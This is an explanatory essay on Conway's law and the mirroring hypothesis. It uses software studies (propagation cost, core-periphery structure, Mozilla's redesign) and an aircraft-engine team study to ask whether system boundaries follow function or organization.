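# Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis: do system boundaries follow function or the organizations that build them?

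## Conway's argument and the mirroring hypothesis

Different people usually design the different parts of compilers, aircraft engines, cars and most other complex products. Do the boundaries between the parts reflect the problem the product solves, or how its makers divided themselves up?

Conway's law, the best-known answer, is the claim that an organization's communication structure, the pattern of who talks to whom, constrains it to produce designs that copy that structure. Melvin Conway, an American programmer and computer scientist, published it in 1968. Management researchers later developed a testable version, the mirroring hypothesis. It is the claim that technical dependencies in a system correspond to organizational ties among its makers, regardless of which causes the other. A technical dependency exists when changing one component may require changing another. An organizational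 tie is a link between people that helps them coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer.

### Conway's argument

In an interview, Conway traced the idea to his time as a graduate student in the late 1950s, when he noticed that computer manufacturers' products were clumsier than what he and a few fellow students were building (Amundsen and Conway, 2016). A committee of government and manufacturers' representatives then produced the first specification of COBOL, a business programming language. The committee pictured a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) as a chain of phases copying data from tape to tape, much like a payroll run. Conway's university had machines with only a couple of thousand characters of memory, so he spent several years working out how a compiler could work in one pass. He concluded that many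 designs can meet one requirement, and that people who organize to build one have already ruled out others they have not thought of.

Conway saw a second case in the Air Force, where he worked on procurement in 1962 and 1963. Conflict-of-interest rules barred each team from designing for the next stage of a project. One team therefore chose the hardware before another chose the software, and the programmers got machines they would not have picked.

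Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that there is "no such thing as a design group which is both organized and unbiased." He based this claim on the order in which design work happens. Someone needs a rough idea of the system's parts before assigning design tasks, so a provisional partition comes before the teams. Once the teams exist, each has a narrower view, and the organization can no longer produce designs that would require communication between people who have no channel for it.

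He then drew the system as a graph, with a point for each subsystem and a line wherever two subsystems communicate. Each subsystem *x* was designed by some group *X*. If a line connects *x* and *y*, then *X* and *Y* must have negotiated an interface, a specification of how the two parts connect; otherwise, they had nothing to negotiate. The graph of the system therefore maps onto the graph of the organization in a way that preserves its lines, which mathematicians call a homomorphism. The two graphs are identical if every subsystem had its own group, but subsystems designed by the same group collapse into a single point on the organization's graph.

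The practical warning in Conway's argument is that if two groups never talk, no working link will appear between their parts. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, stress the word "working" because the two parts may still affect each other in ways nobody has noticed. These latent dependencies can make the system break down.

Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. The concession is fair, because a link would require an agreement even if the groups had started talking because the design called for that link. Conway's claim that the organization shapes the design depends on a further premise, that communication channels are hard to open once the organization is in place. He thought this was truer of larger organizations. The premise is about how people behave,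 so it can't be proved with a graph. Groups also don't always need to talk to agree, since one group can publish a specification and strangers can build to it.

Conway gives three examples of systems that mirror the organizations that built them. A contract research organization had eight people to produce two compilers, and after estimating the difficulty it assigned five to COBOL and three to ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Two military services, ordered to develop a common weapon system, produced after great effort "a copy of their organization chart". A working computer consists of hardware, system software and application programs, which are made respectively by the manufacturer's engineers, the manufacturer's programmers and the customer's programmers.

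These examples are weak evidence. The difficulty of the languages could also explain the compiler example, since the managers assigned more people to COBOL because they judged it harder, and a harder language might have needed more phases no matter who wrote the compiler.

In his discussion of large projects, Conway explains why designs so often resemble the official organization chart. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so eight people form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Managers have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and conventional practice gives each person one superior and at most about seven subordinates. The more people keep to these lines of command when they talk, the more the communication structure, and therefore the design, resembles the chart. Where people talk freely across the chart, Conway's argument gives no reason to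 expect the design to follow the chart. He recommends organizing a design effort according to the need for communication and keeping the organization flexible, because the first design is almost never the best one and changing the design changes who needs to talk.

Conway later recounted that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* printed it in April 1968. That same year, participants at a national symposium on modular programming were calling the idea "Conway's Law", though Conway credits the name to Fred Brooks, who later used it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects. When Brooks quoted Conway's statement that organizations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures of ...", he replaced "designs" with "systems". The slip is small, but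 a design and the running system built from it can have different boundaries, as David Parnas later showed.

### Thompson's argument from tasks to groups

A year before Conway's paper appeared, the sociologist James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* for the opposite direction of influence, from technical work to organizational structure. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that either man knew of the other.

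Thompson took the tasks as given and asked how an organization that aims to be efficient will group the people who perform them. He answered that it groups positions to minimize coordination costs. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the steps. The organization first groups jobs that are reciprocally interdependent, meaning that each supplies the other and the people doing them must keep adjusting to one another. It puts these jobs in one local group with some autonomy. It then groups jobs in sequence, where one person needs another's finished output. It groups people by similarity, so that common rules can coordinate their work, only where neither relation exists.

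When a single group could not contain all the interdependent work, Thompson expected organizations to link the groups concerned into a larger, second-order group, and to use committees and task forces for any interdependence that remained. The hierarchy thus develops from the pattern of the work. Colfer and Baldwin point out that he also assumed conflict grows with interdependence, which makes a common superior useful for settling disputes.

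Thompson and Conway thus make the same prediction for opposite reasons. Their disagreement persists between management scholars and engineers. According to Colfer and Baldwin, management scholars tend to treat technical dependencies as facts of nature and the organization as what can be designed, while engineers tend to see the technical system as malleable and the organization as fixed by precedent and senior managers. Both can be changed, though changing either takes effort.

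### Modules and information hiding

The number of dependencies in a system depends on how the designer divides it, not only on the problem it solves. Parnas (1972) showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* by dividing one small program in two ways.

The program makes an index. It takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For "red brick house", it also prints "brick house red" and "house red brick". The conventional division follows the flowchart, with one module to read the input, one to make the shifts, one to alphabetize them, one to print them, and a fifth to call the others in turn. These modules share tables in memory, so their programmers must all know how the tables are laid out.

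In Parnas's alternative, a separate module stores the lines. Any other module gets a character by calling a function with the line, word and position, so its programmer does not need to know how the storage works. Under this principle, which Parnas called information hiding, each module hides a design decision from the others. He then listed five decisions that somebody might well want to change later and traced which modules each change would affect.

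| Decision that changes | Division by processing step | Division by hidden decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the input | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage only |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | Every module | Line storage only |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifting, alphabetizing and output | Shifting only |
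| Alphabetizing everything once, in advance | Alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizing only |

The choice of division also affects how much the groups have to talk. The flowchart division requires them to design the table formats together, which is a major part of the job, while the other lets them work separately much earlier, once they have agreed on function names and parameters. Parnas defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", which ties the technical idea to the division of labour. In the literature on mirroring, a module is a part of a system with many internal dependencies and few dependencies on other parts. By that standard, the flowchart steps hardly count as modules, although each has a clear name and job.

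This demonstration used one program, which Parnas estimated a good programmer could write in a week or two. He presented his further claim, that the second version is easier to understand, as a subjective judgement. He also found an error in his own design, which shows that designers can create unnecessary dependencies even when they are trying to hide decisions. The interface of his shifting module specified a particular order for the shifts, which nobody needed and which ruled out a version that would have produced them already sorted.

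His most useful observation here is that the two divisions could yield the same program once a machine had assembled it. The boundaries in the code that people write and change can therefore be missing from the program that runs.

### Two matrices

Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring with a pair of square tables. The first, called a dependency matrix or design structure matrix, shows which components or tasks depend on which others. Their example has three tasks, and Task 2 depends on Task 1.

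| Depends on → | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Task 1** | • | | |
| **Task 2** | x | • | |
| **Task 3** | | | • |

The second table has the same shape, with people in place of tasks. Alice has Task 1, Bob has Task 2 and Carol has Task 3. Since Bob's task depends on Alice's, the mirroring hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob, but none between Carol and either of them.

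| Has a tie with → | Alice | Bob | Carol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice** | • | | |
| **Bob** | tie | • | |
| **Carol** | | | • |

Lay one table over the other and the marks fall in the same cells. That is a perfectly mirrored system.

Real projects are less tidy. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, joins to do Task 4. His task depends on Carol's, but she works for a supplier in another city and they have never spoken. Dan shares an office with Alice, whose task is unrelated to his. The combined table now has both kinds of mismatch.

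| | Task 1 (Alice) | Task 2 (Bob) | Task 3 (Carol) | Task 4 (Dan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Task 1 (Alice)** | • | | | |
| **Task 2 (Bob)** | dependency and tie | • | | |
| **Task 3 (Carol)** | | | • | |
| **Task 4 (Dan)** | tie only | | dependency only | • |

A dependency without a tie is dangerous because Carol can change something in good faith, and Dan will find out only when his part stops working. Having a tie where no dependency exists takes some time but may do no harm.

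Colfer and Baldwin claim only that ties are more likely where dependencies exist than where they do not, so Dan's case does not refute the hypothesis. The four people form six pairs. One of the two pairs with a dependency has a tie, compared with one of the four pairs without a dependency. Even this project therefore leans towards mirroring, though six pairs are too few to support a conclusion.

Whether a study finds mirroring depends heavily on what it counts as a tie between people. Conway and Thompson were thinking mainly of communication, but conversations leave few traces, so researchers often record who sits near whom or who works for the same employer. Communication, location and employer tend to go together, but two employees of one large firm may never have met. A study that counts them as tied could find mirroring where a record of their conversations would show none.

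### Three claims under one name

People who cite Conway's law may mean that organization shapes design, that design shapes organization, or that a match between the two improves results. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Conway's own claim is that organization shapes design. The claim would be weaker if groups with very different communication structures built products for the same purpose and those products had the same pattern of dependencies. It would also be weaker if a firm reorganized its teams before starting a new design and the new product was still divided in the same places as the old one.

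Thompson claims that design shapes organization. Colfer and Baldwin give an industry-wide example. After IBM introduced System/360, which they describe as the first modular computer system, specialized makers of single modules could enter the market, and an industry of vertically integrated firms broke up. It would count against Thompson's claim if engineers made two formerly separate parts of a product depend heavily on each other and, years later, the people responsible for those parts had no more contact than before.

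The claim about results, that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones badly, is a recommendation, and Colfer and Baldwin treat it as a separate hypothesis. Slightly over half of the 142 studies they reviewed address it, while the rest cover only whether mirroring occurs. Projects like Dan and Carol's would be evidence against it if they regularly finished as quickly, and with as few faults, as similarly difficult projects whose ties covered every dependency.

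If Conway's story of the weapon system is accurate, the organization shaped the design, and technical dependencies closely matched organizational ties. The story therefore supports the view that organization shapes design. Because Conway presented the result as a failure, it is also evidence, though only from one anecdote, against the view that a match is good for the product. His advice to organize around the need for communication fits Thompson's view, since it asks managers to let the design determine the groups.

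### Why a correlation cannot identify a boundary

The boundaries between the parts of a product, such as a compiler or a set of AI services (AI systems that each perform a bounded task and that other software calls as separate components), may reflect the product's function or the organization that built it. A functional boundary is one across which the task itself creates few dependencies, whoever builds the parts. An organizational boundary is one between teams or firms. In a perfectly mirrored system, the product's low-dependency boundaries coincide with the boundaries between teams, so examining the system cannot show whether the task or the organization determined where the product was divided.

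A border with few dependencies and few ties across it can arise in several ways. The task may have divided naturally at that place, so a manager put one team on each side. The teams may already have been separate, found it hard to talk, and avoided connections that would have made a better product. Or both patterns may have come from something else, such as an earlier product whose parts and departments the firm kept. All of these histories produce the same two matrices. The dependency matrix records the links in the design as it stands. An empty cell can mean that the task needed no link, that it needed one nobody built, or that a dependency exists which nobody has found yet.

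Parnas's index program shows the same problem. If separate groups build the parts of the flowchart division, the shared tables create dependencies between almost all the parts, and the joint work on table formats creates ties between almost all the groups. If separate groups build the parts of the other division, both dependencies and ties are sparse. Both projects mirror well, so a researcher could not tell them apart by the degree of correspondence between the matrices, even though only the second has boundaries that keep most changes within one module.

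The order in which the teams and the design changed gives a researcher some evidence of whether the organization shaped the design or the reverse. Reorganization can also provide evidence. If one team takes over the parts on both sides of a boundary and they soon become more integrated, the old separation probably owed more to the organization than to the task. Firms seldom reorganize for the sake of research, so it is more practical to compare products that do the same job but were built by differently organized groups. A boundary found in all of them is a good candidate for a functional one. If only one product has the boundary, it needs another explanation, and the organization is an obvious possibility.

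## The same software built by firms and by open-source communities

Companies and open-source communities have both written spreadsheets, databases and operating systems, so researchers can hold a product's function roughly constant and see whether its design changes with the organization. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak did this for five kinds of program in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (2012). Their study comes closest to testing Conway's own claim that organization shapes design.

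### Matching the products

An open-source project publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. The larger projects attract many volunteers, who work for different employers in different countries and have no common boss. A software firm typically has a smaller full-time team at one site, with shared goals and managers who can give orders. MacCormack and colleagues call the communities loosely coupled organizations and the firms tightly coupled ones, and predicted that the communities would write more modular software.

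This is a coarser test of mirroring than comparing a table of ties between people with a table of dependencies between tasks. The researchers had no record of who talked to whom, so they could not check whether the people who wrote two interdependent files had any tie. Instead, they compared how closely connected the people were overall with how closely connected the code was. Colfer and Baldwin, who do look for ties between people whose work is interdependent, count open-source projects largely as evidence against mirroring.

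Many open-source projects have just one or two developers, so the researchers considered only widely used ones with at least 300 source files. GnuCash, a personal-finance program, credits 138 contributors, whose email addresses point to 76 organizations and 27 countries.

Firms rarely show their code to outsiders, so the researchers had to use substitutes for most of the commercial half of the sample. Only MyBooks, another finance program, is ordinary closed software, written by a "handful" of programmers at one location. StarWriter and StarCalc came from StarDivision, a German company that Sun Microsystems bought in 1999. Sun then made the code open source, and the researchers used the first open version as a stand-in for the commercial product. They also used published code for Sun's operating system Solaris and for XNU, the kernel (central part) of Apple's Mac OS X. Berkeley DB, a database,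 had an open-source licence, but the researchers classed its makers as tightly coupled because they were a few developers working closely together.

### How far a change can reach

A function is a named piece of code that performs one task and that other code can call. If a function in file 1 calls a function in file 2, file 1 depends on file 2, because a change in file 2 may break file 1. MacCormack and colleagues used a commercial tool to list these calls in each product's source code, then entered them in a dependency matrix with one row and one column for each file. They chose files as the unit of analysis partly because projects assign work to programmers file by file.

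Propagation cost is the average share of a system's components that a change to one component could reach, directly or through others. In a six-component example, A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A therefore depends on F through C and E, without calling it directly. Multiplying the matrix of direct dependencies by itself reveals such chains. The second power shows two-step paths, the third power shows three-step paths, and so on. The calculation adds up these matrices, treats each component as dependent on itself, and counts the filled cells.

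| Component | Depends on, directly or indirectly | Filled cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| B | B, D | 2 |
| C | C, E, F | 3 |
| D | D | 1 |
| E | E, F | 2 |
| F | F | 1 |

Fifteen of the table's 36 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 41.7%. On average, a change to one component could affect 2.5 of the six.

If the call from E to F is removed, three components (A, C and E) no longer depend on F, which leaves 12 filled cells and a propagation cost of 33.3%. If a programmer instead keeps all five calls and adds one from F back to A, the new call closes a loop through A, C, E and F, so each of these four depends on all six components. The filled cells rise to 27 and the propagation cost to 75%, nearly double its original value.

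The measure covers only function calls, so it would miss dependencies through shared data, such as the tables in Parnas's flowchart design. It also measures how far a change could spread, which may be much further than changes actually spread.

The result also depends on how programmers group functions into files. If someone put D and E from the example into one file, B would appear to depend on F, although no function had changed. The propagation cost would rise from 41.7% to 56% (14 of 25 cells).

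### What the pairs show

The open-source product has the lower propagation cost in every pair. The researchers compared two versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, with two commercial systems because one of these, Solaris, is much larger than any Linux release they could compare it with. Density in the table is the share of possible direct dependencies that exist.

| Product | Open source | Firm or small team | Ratio of costs | Density, open source / other |
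| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.74% | MyBooks, 47.14% | 6.1 | 1.4% / 1.9% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.25% | StarWriter, 41.77% | 5.1 | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.62% | StarCalc, 54.31% | 2.3 | 1.6% / 1.4% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.18% | Solaris, 22.59% | 3.1 | 0.11% / 0.08% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.21% | XNU, 24.83% | 3.4 | 0.56% / 0.70% |
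| Database | MySQL, 11.30% | Berkeley DB, 43.23% | 3.8 | 0.9% / 1.9% |

A change to one of the 12,080 files in Solaris could affect about 2,700 files on average. In the larger Linux release, which has 6,675 files, a change could affect about 480 on average.

The number of direct dependencies explains little of this. StarCalc and Solaris have lower densities than their open-source counterparts but much higher propagation costs. Most of the difference comes from how the calls are arranged. In the tightly coupled organizations' products, they form longer chains and loops. Programmers can't easily see such chains, and MacCormack and colleagues remark that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular.

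The study's abstract reports differences of "up to a factor of eight", but the largest ratio within any pair is about six, for GnuCash and MyBooks. Dividing the highest propagation cost in the whole sample (StarCalc) by the lowest (Linux) gives 7.6, which may be the source of the figure. However, StarCalc is a spreadsheet and Linux is an operating system, so that comparison doesn't hold function fixed.

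### Gnumeric

Gnumeric's propagation cost is more than twice that of any other open-source product in the sample, possibly because spreadsheets are hard to divide into modules. StarCalc, also a spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost among the commercial products, which is consistent with this explanation.

MacCormack and colleagues prefer the explanation that Gnumeric's developers were not really a loosely coupled organization. They counted the names in its change log, which records who wrote each change. The top contributor had made almost 40% of the changes, the top four about 70% and the top nine about 90%. In Apache, an open-source web server, the top contributor had made less than 7% and the top four less than 25%. Gnumeric had more than 50 contributors a year at its peak, but the number later fell to between 10 and 15.

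The change log is good evidence that a small group wrote most of Gnumeric, but weaker evidence that the group's small size caused the tangled code. The researchers picked Apache for comparison partly because they already knew its propagation cost was low, so the two projects were chosen with the outcome in mind. They also suggest in a footnote that the tangled code may have kept the group small, because newcomers had to understand so much of Gnumeric before they could safely change anything that they may have given up.

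If Gnumeric's makers were tightly coupled, the spreadsheet pair compares two tightly coupled groups rather than two kinds of organization. One group's code had less than half the propagation cost of the other's, so in that case something besides the looseness of the organization must explain the difference.

### How far five pairs can be trusted

MacCormack and colleagues compared the reach of individual files between the two programs in each pair, and every difference was statistically significant at the 1% level or better. These tests show that the two codebases differ, but they provide little evidence about organizations because the files of one program are not independent observations. A single call can change the reach of hundreds of files at once, as the loop in the six-component example did on a small scale. Any conclusion about firms and communities therefore rests on a sample of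 five pairs.

The paper also gives the chance that all five pairs would point the same way if organization made no difference, which is one in 32, or 3.1%. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, although StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same company. Dropping the spreadsheet pair would remove both this problem and the doubt about Gnumeric, but the chance of the other four agreeing is one in 16, or 6.3%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. It would be wrong to dismiss the result for missing that threshold, because the calculation ignores the size of the gaps, which are large.

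The researchers matched products by type and number of files but did not test what each could do, so the paired products may not do the same job. For example, a finance program from the early 1990s may well have different features from a later one with about as many files.

A related worry is that open-source projects often start once a type of product is mature, so their founders may have learned from earlier designs. The authors answer that Linux and Solaris appeared in 1991 and 1992, and both drew on UNIX, an older system. Solaris is nearly twice the size of the Linux release it is compared with, but in the codebases they have analysed, propagation cost stays level or falls as a system grows, so its size should have favoured Solaris.

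File size could explain part of the result, because bigger files can raise the propagation cost even when the underlying calls are the same. MyBooks, StarWriter and Berkeley DB all have more than twice as many lines of code per file as their counterparts. The study counters that the number of functions per file does not differ in the same way, but for two of these pairs it does: StarWriter has 22.7 functions per file to AbiWord's 12.3, and Berkeley DB has 9.6 to MySQL's 4.6. File size can't explain the whole result, though. In what is probably the study's best evidence, Linux 2.1.32 and XNU are nearly equal in number of files, lines per file and functions per file, but XNU's propagation cost is more than three times as high.

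The organizations in the sample don't all fit neatly into the two categories. XNU, on the commercial side, combines code from the computer company NeXT with a kernel from Carnegie Mellon University. Among the open-source products, AbiWord was started by a firm and taken over by volunteers when the firm ceased operations a year later, and MySQL has had a company behind it. The labels describe who was doing most of the work, but a product can keep parts of an early design after its original developers have left.

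### Why the communities' code is more modular

MacCormack and colleagues do not claim to know what produced the difference. They describe several mechanisms that would all give the same table.

Limits on communication are the explanation closest to Conway's idea. Developers who share an office can solve a problem by asking a colleague how to use code inside that colleague's module, and each such shortcut adds a dependency. Volunteers who never meet have fewer chances to do this, so their modules stay separate without anyone planning it.

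Leaders might instead choose the structure deliberately. A firm competing on speed or features may see little benefit in modularity and give it up for performance. The leaders of an open-source project have a reason to design for modularity from the start, because they need outsiders to be able to change one part without understanding the rest. The organization would still influence the design, but through its leaders' goals, and they could have chosen differently.

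If selection explains the pattern, the design came first and shaped the organization, which is nearer to Thompson's view than to Conway's. Suppose programmers publish many first designs, some modular and some tangled. Volunteers join the modular projects because those are easier to work on, so these projects grow while the others stay small. Researchers who then sample only large, successful projects will find modular code, even if no community ever made its code more modular.

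The authors think several of these mechanisms operate together, with early design choices mattering most at first and the organization mattering more as a system grows. They report that other people had written 95% of Linux within twenty years of Linus Torvalds's first release. Their explanation seems reasonable, but a single snapshot of each product is not enough to separate the mechanisms. Firms and communities differ in pay, authority, location and goals as well as in communication, and the study cannot show which of these differences matter.

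### Large cores in both kinds of code

The same three researchers later examined 1,286 releases of 17 applications in *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014). They looked for cyclic groups, sets of files in which every file depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. In the example above, A, C, E and F formed a cyclic group after the extra call. The researchers call the largest cyclic group in a system its core.

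The researchers say a system has a core-periphery structure if its core contains more than 6% of the files and is at least one and a half times the size of the next-largest cyclic group. Two-thirds of the releases met this test, and another quarter were borderline, with cores containing between 4% and 6% of the files. Only 7% were hierarchical, with no large cyclic group. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the data, and they do not claim that their sample represents software in general. Successive releases of one program also share most of their code, so the 1,286 releases amount to far fewer independent cases.

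In the matched pairs, the open-source product always had the smaller core. The core took up 3.4% of the files in GnuCash and 69.6% in MyBooks. The narrowest gap in percentage points was between Linux, at 6.3%, and XNU, at 28.0%. Baldwin and colleagues say this result and the earlier study together are strong evidence that the organization partly drives the design. But both studies use the same codebases, so the later one is a second measurement of the same sample.

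Their wider data weaken the pattern. The core of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, made up 40.1% of its 703 files, not far below Berkeley DB's 48.8%. If the researchers had paired those two, the database result would have been much weaker. The core of Google's Chrome browser made up 6.2% of its files, a slightly smaller share than in the latest Linux kernel in the sample.

GnuCash is the most awkward case. Over its early releases, its core grew from 13 files to 70, about 30% of the system. In release 1.7.1, the system nearly doubled in size and the core dropped to 16 files, or 3.6%. GnuCash was an open-source project before and after, so the drop did not come from a switch between a firm and an open-source community. The matched-pair study used release 1.8.4, which came after the drop. A comparison using a release from before the drop would have shown a more tangled design.

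The cores also cut across the directories into which programmers sort source files, usually by purpose. In one Linux release, the core's 118 files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories. The core included more than half of the memory-management files but only 18 of the 1,051 files for device drivers, which let the system control particular pieces of hardware. A directory such as "drivers" may therefore mark a real functional boundary, while another that looks just as tidy contains files that depend on much of the system. Baldwin and colleagues found that they could not predict a core from the directory layout or direct dependencies alone.

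### Netscape's redesign of Mozilla

Comparisons between organizations do not show whether one organization could have produced the other's design. The browser maker Netscape provides a rare direct test. O'Reilly's *The Mozilla Project* recounts that in early 1998 Netscape's managers decided to continue developing their main product, Communicator, as open source. The published code, named Mozilla, had been developed inside a company.

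*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) found that the first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. The Mozilla developers then redesigned the code specifically to make it more modular, so that outsiders could work on it. The redesigned version was more modular than both the first version and Linux.

Baldwin and colleagues later sorted Mozilla's files by their relation to the core, before and after the redesign.

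| Share of files | April 1998 | December 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the core | 33% | 15% |
| Used by the core | 13% | 3% |
| Dependent on the core | 27% | 46% |
| Outside this flow of dependencies | 27% | 36% |

These shares give a rough lower bound on the propagation cost. In April, 60% of the files were in the core or depended on it, and a change to any core file or any file the core used (46% of the system) could reach all of them. The propagation cost was therefore at least 0.60 × 0.46, or about 28%. The same calculation for December gives 0.61 × 0.18, or about 11%. The true values are higher because files also depend on others in their own group. Neither month's value is comparable with those for the matched pairs, because the later study counted more kinds of dependency between files.

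Between the October and December releases, the core shrank from 680 files to 223. The whole system also shrank, though by a smaller proportion, so removing code may explain some of the improvement. The new structure lasted as the system later grew from 1,508 files to 3,405, with the core gaining only 46 files.

Mozilla's code became modular in 1998, but in mid-2000 the programmer and open-source advocate Eric Raymond reported in *Epilog* (2000) that the project had not yet attracted the massive outside effort its founders had hoped for. He attributed this mainly to the lack of a version that potential contributors could easily run. Volunteers' choice of projects therefore can't depend on modularity alone. The delay also means that a large outside community cannot have made the code modular in 1998, because Mozilla did not have one yet.

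### What is left of "constrained"

If Conway's word "constrained" means that a tightly coupled firm must write tightly coupled software, Mozilla is a counterexample, because its developers deliberately changed the design within a year.

Conway's argument concerns the communication channels that exist while people are designing, but Netscape's new design fitted a community that its managers only hoped for. A defender of Conway could fairly reply that Netscape redesigned the software because it had already decided to become a different kind of organization. But that would show only that managers can choose an organization and a design to suit each other, which is a much weaker claim than that the organization constrains the design.

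Conway's reasoning is also narrower than his conclusion. It rules out working links between the parts built by groups that never talk, but it doesn't force groups that do talk to make their parts depend on each other. People in one office can agree to keep their modules separate, as the Mozilla developers evidently did. The high propagation costs of the commercial products therefore reflect habit, convenience or a preference for performance, which means the firms were inclined rather than "constrained" to design them that way.

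The stronger word might still be right for the communities. A good test would be a tightly interdependent program whose developers had no way to coordinate. Early GnuCash and PostgreSQL show that open-source code can have a large core, but Gnumeric shows that a few people may write most of an open-source program, and those few may talk constantly. Researchers would need to know which developers communicated, and source code does not record that.

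## Design teams and suppliers of aircraft engines

Researchers usually have to ask people whether they talk to each other where their work is interdependent. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, did this at Pratt & Whitney, an American aircraft engine maker where Rowles worked. They studied the detailed design of the PW4098, a large commercial jet engine that the company developed from an earlier one. For each pair of components, they recorded whether one depended on the other and whether the teams responsible had talked.

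### Measuring interfaces and conversations

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses the hot gas to spin turbines that drive the fan and compressors. Pratt & Whitney divided the PW4098 into eight systems, including the fan, the combustion chamber and the high-pressure turbine, and each system into five to ten components. Each of the 54 components had its own design team, and the company grouped these teams by system. Six more teams had no hardware of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole. One of them dealt with rotor dynamics, the behaviour of the spinning parts.

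The researchers began by interviewing engineers who knew the engine's architecture well. They recorded a design interface wherever one component depended on another to work. The dependency could be spatial or structural, or it could involve material, energy or information passing between the two. In the low-pressure turbine, for instance, designers have to prevent the vanes from passing vibration to the blades.

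The engineers rated each of the five types of dependency from −2 to +2, with negative numbers for harmful effects. The researchers ignored the signs and added up the ratings, so an interface could score up to 10. They called interfaces that scored 4 or less weak and the rest strong. A weak interface could therefore still include two dependencies rated −2 or +2.

They then surveyed key members of the teams, and 57 of the 60 teams answered. They counted a conversation if one team had asked another directly for technical information during detailed design, and the exchange was frequent or critical enough to register on a six-point scale. For the three teams that did not answer, they assumed that any contact another team reported had gone both ways.

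Both measures have a direction. The blades may depend on the vanes without the reverse being true, and one team may ask another for information without giving any. The 54 components therefore form 54 × 53, or 2,862, ordered pairs.

### Where interfaces and conversations coincided

The researchers compared the matrix of interfaces between components with the matrix of conversations between teams, leaving out the six integration teams because they had no components to compare.

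| | Interface | No interface | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Conversation** | 349 (12.2%) | 74 (2.6%) | 423 |
| **No conversation** | 220 (7.7%) | 2,219 (77.5%) | 2,439 |
| **Total** | 569 | 2,293 | 2,862 |

The two matrices agree in 90% of the cells, but this figure overstates the mirroring. Most of the agreement comes from pairs of unrelated components whose teams did not talk. Guessing that no two teams ever talked would have been right for about 85% of the pairs.

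Teams talked in 61% of the pairs with an interface and in 3% of those without, so conversation was about 19 times as likely where there was an interface. That is strong mirroring by Colfer and Baldwin's definition, but 39% of the interfaces that the company's own experts had identified had no matching direct conversation.

Some of those 220 gaps were probably harmless. The PW4098 was based on an earlier engine, so many interfaces had not changed and teams could rely on what they already knew. Many interfaces also combined a spatial constraint meant to stay fixed with a structural or thermal load that changed, and two teams in the same group often heard about such changes from a third team they both dealt with. Sosa and colleagues found statistical evidence of this indirect route only within groups, so it would not have filled the gaps between groups.

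### Borders between systems

In their online supplement, Sosa and colleagues give separate match rates for pairs within one system and pairs in different systems. These rates and the number of components in each system are enough to reconstruct the counts.

| Pairs of components | Teams talked, with an interface | Teams talked, without an interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same system | 187 of 231 (81%) | 21 of 97 (22%) |
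| In different systems | 162 of 338 (48%) | 53 of 2,196 (2.4%) |

The eight systems qualify as modules, since 70% of the possible interfaces within systems exist, compared with 13% of those between them. But more interfaces are between systems (338) than within them (231), because nearly eight times as many pairs are possible between systems. Even when a complex product is divided sensibly, separate groups can therefore still have hundreds of dependencies to manage.

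Most of the mismatches were across the borders between systems. These included 176 of the 220 interfaces without a matching conversation and 53 of the 74 conversations without a matching interface.

One of the study's statistical results seems to contradict this. Sosa and colleagues expected borders between groups to weaken the association between interfaces and conversations, but it was stronger across borders than within them. The table shows how both can be true. Teams in the same group talked fairly often even without an interface, so an interface made a conversation only about four times as likely. Between groups, conversations were so rare that an interface made one about 20 times as likely, yet more than half of the interfaces still had no matching conversation.

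The cells of the matrix are not independent observations. One team that communicates a lot can fill a whole row, and when one team asks another for information, the other often asks for some in return. The tests on source files in the software study failed to account for this kind of dependence. The researchers here accounted for it with a family of network models called p\*, which estimate how likely each tie is given the other ties in the network, and the association was still stronger across borders.

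Weak interfaces accounted for 150 of the 220 gaps. Teams talked about 72% of strong interfaces and 53% of weak ones overall, but across borders the figures were 54% and 45%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When asked later, engineers said that many strong interfaces across borders had looked weak to the teams involved, which had made no plans to deal with them. Managers therefore couldn't assume that teams would talk to each other just because a dependency was important.

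Whether teams discussed an interface also seemed to depend on the kind of system. Sosa and colleagues call a system modular if its interfaces with other systems are concentrated among a few physical neighbours, and integrative if they reach most of the engine. Six of the eight systems were modular. The two integrative ones were the mechanical components and the "externals and controls", whose parts are spread throughout the engine. Teams talked about 54% of the interfaces between systems when at least one was integrative, but only 36% when both were modular.

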